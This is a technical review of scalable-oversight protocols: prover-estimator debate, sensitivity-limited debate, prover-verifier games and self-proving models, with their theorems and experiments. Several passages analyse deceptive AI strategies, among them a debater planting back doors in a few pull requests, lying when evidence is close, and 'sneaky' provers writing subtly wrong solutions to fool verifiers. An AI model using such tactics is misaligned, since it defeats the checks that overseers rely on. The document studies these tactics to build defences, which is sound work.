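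The theorem therefore needs a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the chance that the aggregator gives the wrong verdict is at most ρ times ε. If all 20 sub-claims must hold, ρ is 20, because errors of 5% can make the verdict wrong every time. If the claim fails only when at least five of the 20 sub-claims fail, ρ is 4. Errors of ε allow Bob at most 20ε false sub-claims on average, and he needs five at once, so he can overturn the claim at most 4ε of the time. ρ is the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use.

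The first version of the paper, from June 2025, got this definition wrong. It limited Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his estimate for each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits only his marginal probabilities, meaning his estimate for each sub-claim by itself.

The difference matters because Bob can make his errors coincide. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described a stable argument as one where believing each sub-claim with 90% probability should lead Bob to believe the main claim with, say, 95%. That works if the remaining doubts are independent. But Bob can assign a 10% chance to all the sub-claims failing together, which leaves each sub-claim and the main claim at 90%. His conditional probabilities are then badly wrong, since he thinks that if one sub-claim fails, the rest are certain to fail.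 The old condition therefore didn't cover this strategy. Under the corrected definition, errors don't necessarily shrink between the sub-claims and the main claim, and ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims.

The second condition, provability, requires Alice to have a strategy that correctly answers every sub-claim in the tree of possible debates, including those a particular debate never reaches. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explained that without this condition one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that nominally supplies plenty of independent evidence. The theorem also covers only questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have an argument that people could check step by step.

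### Why honesty pays

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an argument is provable and ρ-stable, an honest Alice's expected payoff is at least ρ^−(d+1), however much computing power Bob has. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

The proof depends on giving later rounds more weight. The human verdict counts in full, the last split counts for 1/ρ, the split before it for 1/ρ², and so on. With d splits, the initial reward counts for ρ^−(d+1). With ρ = 4 and two splits, Alice collects only the initial reward of 1/64 if Bob is honest. If he denies her true claim outright, she loses that 1/64, but he then has to contradict himself or keep lying until the human verdict. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 1/4 on some sub-claim after the first split, and by at least 1/16 after the second. Alice always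 follows the sub-claim where he is furthest from the truth.

| Where Bob returns to the truth | His error on the current claim, at least | Weight of the reward | Alice gains at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Human verdict | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Wherever Bob stops, he saves 1/64 by lying and loses at least 1/16. A constant reward per round wouldn't have this effect, because his error may have become very small by the time the human gives a verdict.

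The calculation fails if Alice's argument is less stable than the protocol assumes. Suppose the weights are set for ρ = 4, but each claim that is split holds only if all 20 of its sub-claims hold. Bob can then lie and be off by only 1/20 after the first split and 1/400 after the second. Alice ends up with 1/400 instead of 1/64, so Bob does better by lying.

### Why lying earns almost nothing

Soundness doesn't need either condition. For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

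ρ^−(d+1) × (the fraction of questions she answers correctly) + η,

where η can be as small as we like if Bob is large enough.

This Bob often doesn't know the true answers, but his estimates only have to be indistinguishable from them to Alice. This means that for any test Alice could run, replacing samples from Bob's distribution with the true answers changes the average result over the questions by less than some small δ.

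Alice's reward in each round is a test of this kind, so replacing the sampled answers with the true ones would change it by less than δ. With the true answers, the aggregator would return the truth about the current claim, and Alice could gain only by knowing in which direction Bob's earlier estimate of that claim was wrong. That estimate was also indistinguishable from the truth, which limits this gain to another δ. She therefore earns less than 2δ per round. Her only other reward is the initial one, and she must answer the question correctly to receive it in full.

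To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who gives all 2^q combinations equal probability. If some test can distinguish his answers from the truth, they shift his probabilities in the direction the test indicates, and they repeat this until no test succeeds. A regret bound like the one for Hedge limits the number of corrections to the order of 2^q/δ². The finished Bob is a circuit that applies these corrections in turn, using Alice's strategy for each.

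Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, so training has to find him by another method.

His size is of the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. The exponential factor comes from listing a probability for every combination of answers. It is 512 for three sub-claims, about 33,000 for five and about a billion for ten. For the 20 sub-claims in the examples, it would be about 10^18. The number of sub-claims per split therefore has to stay constant as questions get longer, and a longer argument has to use more splits instead.

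More splits also have a drawback, because each one shrinks the honest payoff, and η must be smaller than that payoff to be meaningful. With five sub-claims per split, a claim that fails when two of them fail (ρ = 2.5), four splits, and η at 1% of the honest payoff, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10^14 times n, before any constant factors. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is accurate for how it grows with n but not for multipliers this large.

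### A pull request as the question

Because Alice answers with one bit, the pull request has to be part of the question, as in "Does this pull request do what the task requires?" If somebody else supplies the pull requests, the theorem applies directly. But in the paper's example, the first debater also writes the pull request. The theorems don't cover this case, so the following argument is an inference from them, not a published result.

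First, the payoff rewards Alice for answering correctly, not for writing a good pull request. She could submit broken code, truthfully answer that it doesn't work, and collect the full honest payoff. To prevent this, the rules would have to make her always answer "yes". The fraction of questions she answers correctly would then equal the fraction of her pull requests that are acceptable, so the payoff would reward good work.

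With that change, soundness seems to carry over. The proof works for any distribution of questions, and fixing Alice's strategy fixes the distribution of her pull requests. If she can write acceptable pull requests with provable and stable arguments for nearly all tasks, the calculation that gave a fraction 1 − 5ε of correct answers now implies that less than a fraction 5ε of her pull requests are unacceptable. However, when training changes how Alice writes code, it changes both the questions Bob faces and how she argues about them, and either change may make his old estimates wrong.

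The guarantee is also an average, so a few bad outputs barely affect it. Suppose Alice writes 100,000 pull requests and puts a back door in ten of them, all in code that handles passwords. Even if Bob exposes every one, she loses only 0.01% of the honest payoff. The theorem allows for training that stops slightly short of an equilibrium. For ε = 1%, Alice can fall short of her best strategy by up to 1% of the honest payoff, which is 100 times her loss here. She therefore satisfies the theorem, although the ten back doors may do more harm than thousands of ordinary bugs.

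Limiting unacceptable pull requests to one in 100,000 would require lowering ε from 1% to 0.0002%. Bob's size grows with 1/η², so Bob would have to be 25 million times larger, and provability and stability could each fail on at most two tasks in a million. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* limits its claim about debate combined with continued training to low-stakes contexts, where a few errors do little harm.

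Another difficulty is that Alice may know where a flaw is when Bob doesn't. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this, Irving replied that the paper assumes the two have the same abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model, and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. He accepted that the result wouldn't hold against a much stronger or very different Alice. When Alice writes the output, these assumptions must also hold for the writing process. If she used a random number to choose where to put a back door and then deleted the number, a copy of her might be no better at finding the back door than anyone else.

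Long outputs also tend to be unstable, because many of them are acceptable only if every part is. For example, a pull request might have 625 functions that all must work. With five sub-claims per split, it takes four splits to get from the pull request to a single function, and each split has a ρ of 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal, which is 5^4, or 625, here. Checking functions at random would do as well. If ρ were 2.5 at each split, about 39 debates would be enough.

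They suggest that Alice can make her case more stable with good test coverage. Bob may doubt any one test, but the tests together can still make it likely that the code works. If Alice has instead put all the logic into one giant function that nobody understands, Bob can give her claims low probabilities and she won't know which of those probabilities to dispute. Tests make the argument for a single function more stable, but they don't change the four splits above it, where one broken function still breaks the whole pull request.

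The paper raises the possibility that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every detail, such as mathematical lemmas, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. A long research report would contain both kinds of claim. It isn't known whether most important claims fall neatly into one class or the other.

### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

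Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post, but she didn't think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscation is a problem. She had always regarded it as a problem of completeness, because anyone can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano had described was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones, and she said the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in their post.

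Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, asked Barnes whether she had known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness. If so, he thought the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. He also asked whether she thought the Bobs in the proof were too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes confirmed that she had known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

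They agree about the mathematics. The protocol does more than ignore every suspicious argument, because it accepts stable ones, including some too long to write out. But it does not accept correct arguments that are unstable, such as the honest physics arguments of 2020.

The protocol's practical value therefore depends on how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought counterexamples were easy to find, citing Christiano's example of an AI that learns to translate a language without seeing a translation. The AI may translate a sentence correctly without having an argument for its translation that a person could follow.

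Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a general way to achieve stability by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, an idea they trace to von Neumann. They proved that this works under the first version's definition of stability. Someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. For example, twenty tests that share one mistaken assumption about the input are little better than a single test.

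Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in that argument.

### The protocol in practice

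The paper recommends that experimenters give the debaters different roles, ask Bob for explicit probabilities and update him several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a Bob who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou (2026) followed this advice in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first full test of the protocol with trained language models.

The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Bob trained after every batch of debates to match the judge's verdicts on the sub-claims, and Alice trained after every fifth batch.

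Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probability estimates were all close to 50%.

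Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, since an equilibrium can reward honesty even if training can't reach it. That may be true, but their results are weak evidence for it. They also report that Alice still behaved much like the original model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a trained Alice would do. An Alice who can't write relevant sub-claims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so they didn't test obfuscation. Bob's training also used verdicts on sub-claims at every level, whereas the protocol is supposed to need only one human answer at the end.

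Researchers at Arcadia Alignment have tested debate on outputs that an AI writes itself, including programs and formal proofs. In their *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, one model proposes a solution and another criticises it, without using probabilities or splitting the problem into sub-claims. Next, they want to try protocols that split a problem recursively.

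## Debate with a limit on how sensitive an argument may be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates have to suit one particular Alice, and the guarantee holds only on average. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without estimates from Bob. Alice says which of her sub-claims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument depends too heavily on a few of them, which wins him the debate, or picks one at random to pursue.

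In their example, an AI agent has carried out a social science research project, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed that the claim holds if a majority of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them pass this test. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 pass, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking one that doesn't pass.

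Now suppose Alice says that only 50 pass. A single false claim among these would overturn the majority, so Bob's chance of finding it with one check could be as low as one in 50, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

### The rules

Before the debate, Alice and Bob agree on an aggregator, a number of splits d and a sensitivity limit ρ. Alice starts by answering the question with a yes or a no. At each split, she divides the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the aggregator's verdict from these answers contradicts her answer to the current claim, she loses immediately. Bob then calculates how sensitive the verdict is to her answers, and she loses if the result is above ρ. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and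 the debate moves on to it. After d splits, a person answers the remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if that answer matches hers.

### Calculating the sensitivity

A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the verdict. Suppose a report concludes that a drug works, and the agreed rule is that the trial data must be genuine and at least two of three analyses must be sound. Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. The smallest sensitive blocks are the claim about the data alone and any pair of claims about the analyses.

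Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the best value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B and

maximise the sum of all w_B, where no weight is negative and, for each sub-claim, the blocks that contain it have a total weight of at most 1.

For the drug, the best choice is a weight of 1 on the data and 1/2 on each pair of analyses, for a total weight of 2.5. Each analysis belongs to two pairs, so the weights covering it add up to 1.

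Dividing these weights by 2.5 gives the probabilities that best hide an error. The data are false 40% of the time, and each pair of analyses is unsound 20% of the time. Bob has a 40% chance of finding an error whichever sub-claim he checks.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same best value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i and

minimises the sum of all t_i, where no weight is negative and the weights within each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

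The solution is 1 for the data and 1/2 for each analysis, which again adds up to 2.5. Bob's probability of picking sub-claim i is its share of the total:

p_i = t_i / (t_1 + … + t_q).

He therefore picks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If the data are false, he has a 40% chance of catching the error, and he has the same chance of picking an unsound analysis if two are unsound. If he picked uniformly, he would catch false data only 25% of the time. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ if the sensitivity is at most ρ.

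The word "fractional" comes from allowing weights between 0 and 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that restricting the weights to whole numbers turns the two programs into counting problems. The first finds the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is two in the drug example. The dual finds the fewest sub-claims that include at least one from every block, which is three. With fractional weights, both answers are 2.5.

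In the example with 66 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use exact fractions of a large literature, with two-thirds in support and one-sixth needed to overturn the majority. With 50 of 99 papers in support, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. If a claim needs all n of its sub-claims to be true, the sensitivity is n.

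The random checks that Chen and colleagues use in place of Bob correspond to giving every answer the same weight. In the drug example, equal weights would all have to be 1, so they would total 4 instead of 2.5. Their scheme also needs the whole computation in advance, whereas Alice can produce her sub-claims as the debate proceeds.

Symmetry makes the calculation easy for a majority vote. The calculation could be much harder for an arbitrary rule over 99 sub-claims, because there are about 6 × 10^29 sets of sub-claims and each sensitive set adds a constraint, so in practice the agreed rule has to be simple.

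### Why a false claim gets caught

Completeness is easy to show. If honest Alice has an argument in which every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ, and she can answer every sub-claim correctly, then she wins every run whatever Bob does. She wins because she passes both checks at each split and the person agrees with her at the end.

For soundness, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her split passes both checks. Correcting exactly the sub-claims she answered wrongly would make the aggregator return the truth about the current claim, which is the opposite of her answer, so those sub-claims form a sensitive block. By the dual's constraint, their weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer.

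The same reasoning applies at the next split, even if she has adapted it to Bob's choice. After d splits, the probability that she has lost or is defending a false answer in front of the person is at least

ρ^−d.

Neither debater needs to know which sub-claims are false. Bob chooses at random, so an obfuscated argument that hides the flaw from him does not affect how he chooses.

An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her claim the first time she loses. With ρ = 4 and three splits, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 293 runs catch it with probability at least 99%. The table compares this with more sensitive arguments, assuming 99 sub-claims at each of three splits and a limit high enough to allow those arguments.

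| Alice's answers and the rule | Sensitivity | A run catches a false claim at least | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds true, majority needed | 4 | 1 time in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 50 | 1 time in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 true, all needed | 99 | 1 time in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The full argument has 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims at its lowest level. In the first row, the judge asks a person about 293 of them. In the last row, random sampling takes more than four times as many questions as checking every sub-claim.

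### Could a cleverer protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct. Any protocol that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, whatever the human answers are, then needs at least

(1 − 2ε) ρ^d

questions to the human-judgment oracle. For ρ = 4, three splits and a 1% error rate, that is 63 questions, so a better protocol might save a factor of four or five on the 293 runs. If all 99 sub-claims are needed at each split, the bound is about 951,000 questions, or 98% of the bottom claims.

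The proof considers an error placed where the checker is least likely to look. However the checker chooses its questions, at least one sensitive block of bottom claims receives few of them. Reversing the human answers in that block changes the correct verdict, but the checker notices only if it asks about the block. With m questions, the chance that it does is at most m/ρ^d.

The bound counts Bob's questions to the oracle together with the judge's, and the theorem even assumes that Bob is honest and helps the judge. Because the bound includes Bob's questions, it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one question but the debaters work through the whole argument. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can let the judge read very few bits because their Bob is all-powerful and always knows where the error is.

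The theorem makes two assumptions that matter for real outputs: the oracle is a black box, so the only way to learn a human answer is to ask for it, and the bottom questions are all different. If 99 sub-claims all depend only on whether one dataset is genuine, a single question settles them, however sensitive the argument looks. Parts of a real report often share a source like this, so some reports should be easier to check than the bound suggests. The theorem also takes Alice's tree of sub-claims as given, but she may have a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

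### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee is worst-case because the limit of ρ^−d applies to each question separately, so rare lies are no safer than common ones. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, an Alice who put back doors in ten of 100,000 pull requests lost almost none of her reward, even if Bob exposed all ten. Under the new guarantee, if the claim that a pull request has no back door had an argument with ρ = 4 and three splits, 293 debates about any one of those ten would expose its back door with 99% probability. People would have to run those debates on every pull request they wanted to protect. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and using computation to check them.

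Honest play is also a dominant strategy, because Bob's instructions are the same for every Alice. This is particularly useful when Alice writes the output as well as defending it. In the earlier protocol, training could change how she wrote code and leave Bob's estimates out of date, or she could know about a flaw that a copy of her couldn't find. Neither problem affects the new proof, which doesn't rely on Bob's ability to judge the code. The new protocol also allows more sub-claims. The earlier bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about 2.5 × 10^89 when q is 99.

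Dominance holds only when the debate is repeated enough times. In a single run, if Bob happened to know which sub-claim was false, he would do better to pick it than to follow the prescribed probabilities. Letting him do this would be harmless, because an honest Alice wins whichever sub-claim he picks.

### When every claim must be true

In the example from Li and colleagues, the agent produces a research paper and a codebase, but they describe a debate about one claim in the paper. They don't say how to combine verdicts on separate claims into a verdict on the whole paper. The obvious rule is that every claim must be true.

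By this rule, a paper with q claims has a sensitivity of q. A single false claim makes the paper unacceptable, and Bob can do no better than pick one of the q claims at random, so the protocol saves no work compared with checking every claim.

Rearranging the argument doesn't help. Take an argument with T steps, all of which must be correct, and repeatedly cut it in half, as in the 2018 proof. Each split has only two sub-claims and a sensitivity of 2, which looks very safe. But it takes log₂ T splits to reach a single step, and

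2^(log₂ T) = T.

In an argument with a million steps, Bob makes about 20 choices and has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the faulty step, the same as if he had picked a step at random. Halving worked well in the 2018 version because Bob knew which half contained the error.

The cost is more manageable if only the top split is so demanding. Suppose a report makes 200 claims that must all be true, and each rests on two further splits with a sensitivity of 4, such as clear majorities of independent evidence. Li and colleagues set one limit for the whole debate, and a limit of 200 would guarantee only that a run catches a false report one time in 200³, or eight million. But their proof handles one split at a time, so the same reasoning should work with a different limit at each. This is an inference from the proof, not a theorem in the paper. It gives

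200 × 4 × 4 = 3,200,

and 14,735 runs for 99% probability. Holding a separate debate about each claim would cost nearly the same, at 72 runs per claim or 14,400 in total, and would also show which claim was false.

The multiplication is probably unavoidable for a black-box protocol, because the proof of the lower bound also works one split at a time. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) contains a similar case, where a rule with sensitivity n is placed above rules with sensitivity about √n, and the combination has sensitivity about n^(3/2), the product of the two.

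A report with more false claims takes fewer runs to catch. If ten of the 200 claims are false, Bob is ten times as likely to start with a false one as when only one is false, and 1,472 runs are enough. A long report with a single false claim, whether a mistake or a deliberate lie, takes many more.

People can reduce the number of runs by accepting a report if at least 180 of its 200 claims are true, instead of requiring all of them to be true. If Alice says that all 200 are true, 21 of them have to be false to overturn the verdict. The top sensitivity falls from 200 to 200/21, or about 9.5, and 700 runs are enough instead of 14,735. However, an acceptable report can contain 20 false claims, one of which might be its main recommendation.

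A mixed rule reduces this problem. Suppose five critical claims must all be true and fewer than 20 of the other 195 may be false. The critical claims contribute 5 to the sensitivity and the others contribute 195/20, for a total of 14.75. About 1,085 runs are then enough to catch an unacceptable report with 99% probability. Somebody has to decide which five claims are critical, and the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in that choice.

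The rule must also capture what makes a report acceptable. Li and colleagues mention that the agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then report the most surprising one, a requirement that a task description might never state. A paper that did this could still contain only true claims, so a rule that only counts true claims would accept it.

The same difficulty arises further down the debate. When Alice lists 99 papers, the majority view among them is meaningful only if she hasn't left out papers that disagree. The theory addresses this by defining an aggregator that may accept a split only if correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the claim, and people must be able to verify this easily. The aggregator may reject good splits that are hard to verify. For a literature search, deciding whether a list of papers is fair may be as hard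 as answering the original question.

### True claims that Alice can't defend

Some honest arguments have no version with low sensitivity, since every step in a long mathematical proof, for example, may be essential. Both the new protocol and the earlier one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject such arguments. Li and colleagues argue that when every step depends on imprecise human judgment, we should distrust a conclusion that one wrong step would overturn.

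That is sensible advice for a judge, but it can reward lying. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers pass, and the limit is 4. If Alice truthfully says that a majority pass, her argument has a sensitivity of 50 and she loses at once. If she says that only 33 pass, the argument against a majority has a sensitivity of 3.9, within the limit. She has lied about 17 papers, and Bob picks one of those with probability 17/66, so in a debate with a single split she wins about 74% of the time by lying.

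This follows from the rules and doesn't contradict the theorems, since completeness covers only questions where Alice has an honest argument within the limit. Sixteen runs would expose the lie with 99% probability, so the judge would still be safe. But if training rewarded Alice for each run separately, she would learn to exaggerate whenever the evidence was close. Rewarding her only for surviving a whole batch of runs would remove most of the benefit of lying, though it would give her no reason to tell the truth.

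Honest Alice also has to answer every sub-claim correctly, including ones that make no difference to the conclusion. Several mistakes wouldn't overturn a majority of 66 to 33, but a single one can make Alice lose. Suppose she makes three innocent mistakes among the 66 papers at the final split. The claim they support is still true, yet she loses about 4.5% of the time because Bob sometimes picks one of the mistakes. With three splits, a dishonest Alice who spreads her lies carefully can lose less than 2% of the time, so the judge can't tell the two apart by who loses more often. Over 293 runs, both are almost certain to be rejected.

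This condition is demanding because Bob might ask about any of the nearly one million sub-claims at the bottom. Alice must be able to answer them all, even though each run reaches only one. An AI that recognises good conclusions from experience, like the physicists in the debates of 2020, may not be able to reliably answer the smaller questions.

Mistakes by the human judge cause a similar problem that is easier to fix. If people answer 1% of the final questions wrongly at random, a perfect Alice survives 293 runs only about 5% of the time. Asking five people each question and taking the majority answer raises her chance of surviving to 99.7%.

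Training also becomes difficult when ρ^−d is small. In the report with 200 claims, one well-hidden false claim might lose Alice only one debate in 3,200. If she wins the other 3,199, almost all her rewards for that report are the same as for an acceptable one. Her innocent mistakes elsewhere could easily affect her reward more than the lie does. Alice gets the best possible score under the protocol by being honest, but the advantage over lying may be too small for training to pick up.

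### Opening the black box

A substantially more efficient protocol would have to break one of the lower bound's assumptions. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute, or the protocol could be given more than question-and-answer access to human judgment.

Classical interactive proofs get much of their power from using the internal steps of the computation being checked. Li and colleagues think this approach is implausible for human judgment, because it would require something like the code that produces the judgment. The one-query protocol of Chen and colleagues shows what could be achieved with a milder assumption, low-degree polynomial structure. The protocol works even when a single wrong answer would change the conclusion, because with this structure any false answer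 leads to errors at almost all the points the judge might check. They see this as a first step towards protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

A neural network trained to predict human answers has code that a protocol could inspect. But a proof about the network would only establish what it predicts, and if Alice knew where its predictions differed from people's answers, she could build her argument on those questions.

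## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Training a neural network against an opponent that searches for its mistakes can make the network harder to exploit. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game that does this with a single prover and no opposing debater.

In the game, the prover sends one message about a yes-or-no question to the verifier, a weaker network, which then answers the question. The verifier's reward depends on answering correctly, while the prover's depends on getting a "yes", whatever the right answer is. The prover therefore does best by helping the verifier see the truth when the right answer is yes and by deceiving it when the right answer is no. The goal is a verifier that accepts every true claim when given the right message and rejects every false claim whatever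 the message.

### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who picks a strategy first and when the players learn the question. Reaching an equilibrium is equivalent to having a complete and sound verifier in only two of them. In both, the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does and before either player knows the question. The verifier can commit to accepting only valid proofs, and the prover's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists.

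If the prover commits first, it does better by sending useless messages than helpful ones. Suppose half the questions have the answer "yes", and the prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages are useless, the verifier can only assign 50% each time, and the loss is 0.69. If they lead the verifier to give the right answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is "yes" and 2.30 when it is "no", or 1.20 on average. Anil and colleagues call sending useless messages "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of flooding the media with disinformation.

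If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring all messages and the prover sending useless ones, because neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" for a question whose answer is yes, and be right without checking anything.

In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign but could see only part of the image. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected about 99% of the false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all the false ones.

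### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the game on written solutions to school mathematics problems with known numerical answers. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old, and the verifier usually had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

In each round of training, a fresh verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the initial model and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier, with a prompt that randomly assigned it a helpful or sneaky role. In both roles, it earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but the answer had to be right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions went into the next verifier's training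 data, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next.

The tricks became subtler. In one late solution, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution sets up the division correctly but gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each person pays $100 instead of $75.

The best-performing reward penalized any solution that the verifier scored below average, whether or not the answer suited its helpful or sneaky role. A reward that prioritized whether the answer suited the role worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly became so different in style that the verifier could tell them apart without looking for errors.

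To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers only to deceive them. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attack, each limited to 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks kept working against the smaller verifiers for several more rounds. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one solution turned a question about a father's age into a sum of dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could easily predict its mistakes.

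### What people could check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. Training the prover with the verifier raised accuracy about half as much, but people could check its solutions as well as they could check the initial model's. The researchers call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

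These results come from 15,983 judgments by 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The study left out problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The results are good evidence that a small verifier can help make solutions readable for people with little time.

There is much less evidence that people can resist deliberate deception. The main study used solutions from the helpful prover, so the wrong ones weren't written to mislead. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch comes from a pilot study with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain why their accuracy fell.

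Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite a finished solution to make it readable, so that the first could focus on accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) developed this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee design a game whose equilibria correspond to faithful, checkable translations. A faithful translation also preserves wrong answers, so the checker still has to catch them.

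### A right number isn't a right solution

In the 2024 experiment, the yes-or-no question is whether a solution is correct, meaning that its final number matches the known answer. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gets the right number and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong number, for every problem and every prover from the same family of models.

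The labels assess only the short answer, not the written solution, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct, and the helpful prover earns reward for it. The written solution serves as evidence for the answer, as a debate transcript does. The hope is that clear, valid steps are the easiest way to convince a verifier that can't reliably solve the problem by itself.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is equivalent to perfect completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the prover can learn any function from problems to solutions. They acknowledge that real language models don't satisfy this assumption and that training may not find the equilibrium. In practice, the method therefore offers a measured success rate on test problems and the results of a few attacks instead of a guarantee for every problem.

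### Guarantees for every input

One way to keep the stronger guarantee is to write the verifier by hand. In Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a model gives an output y for an input x, and a fixed program then questions the model about it. Soundness means that for every input, every wrong output and every prover, however powerful,

Pr[the verifier accepts y] ≤ s.

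This guarantee holds in the worst case and doesn't depend on how the model was trained, because it comes from a mathematical proof about the verifier. Only the model's ability to convince the verifier is measured as an average over inputs. A model is "β-self-proving" if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, it produces an output and convinces the verifier that the output is correct with probability at least β. Such a model therefore gives the correct output with probability at least β − s.

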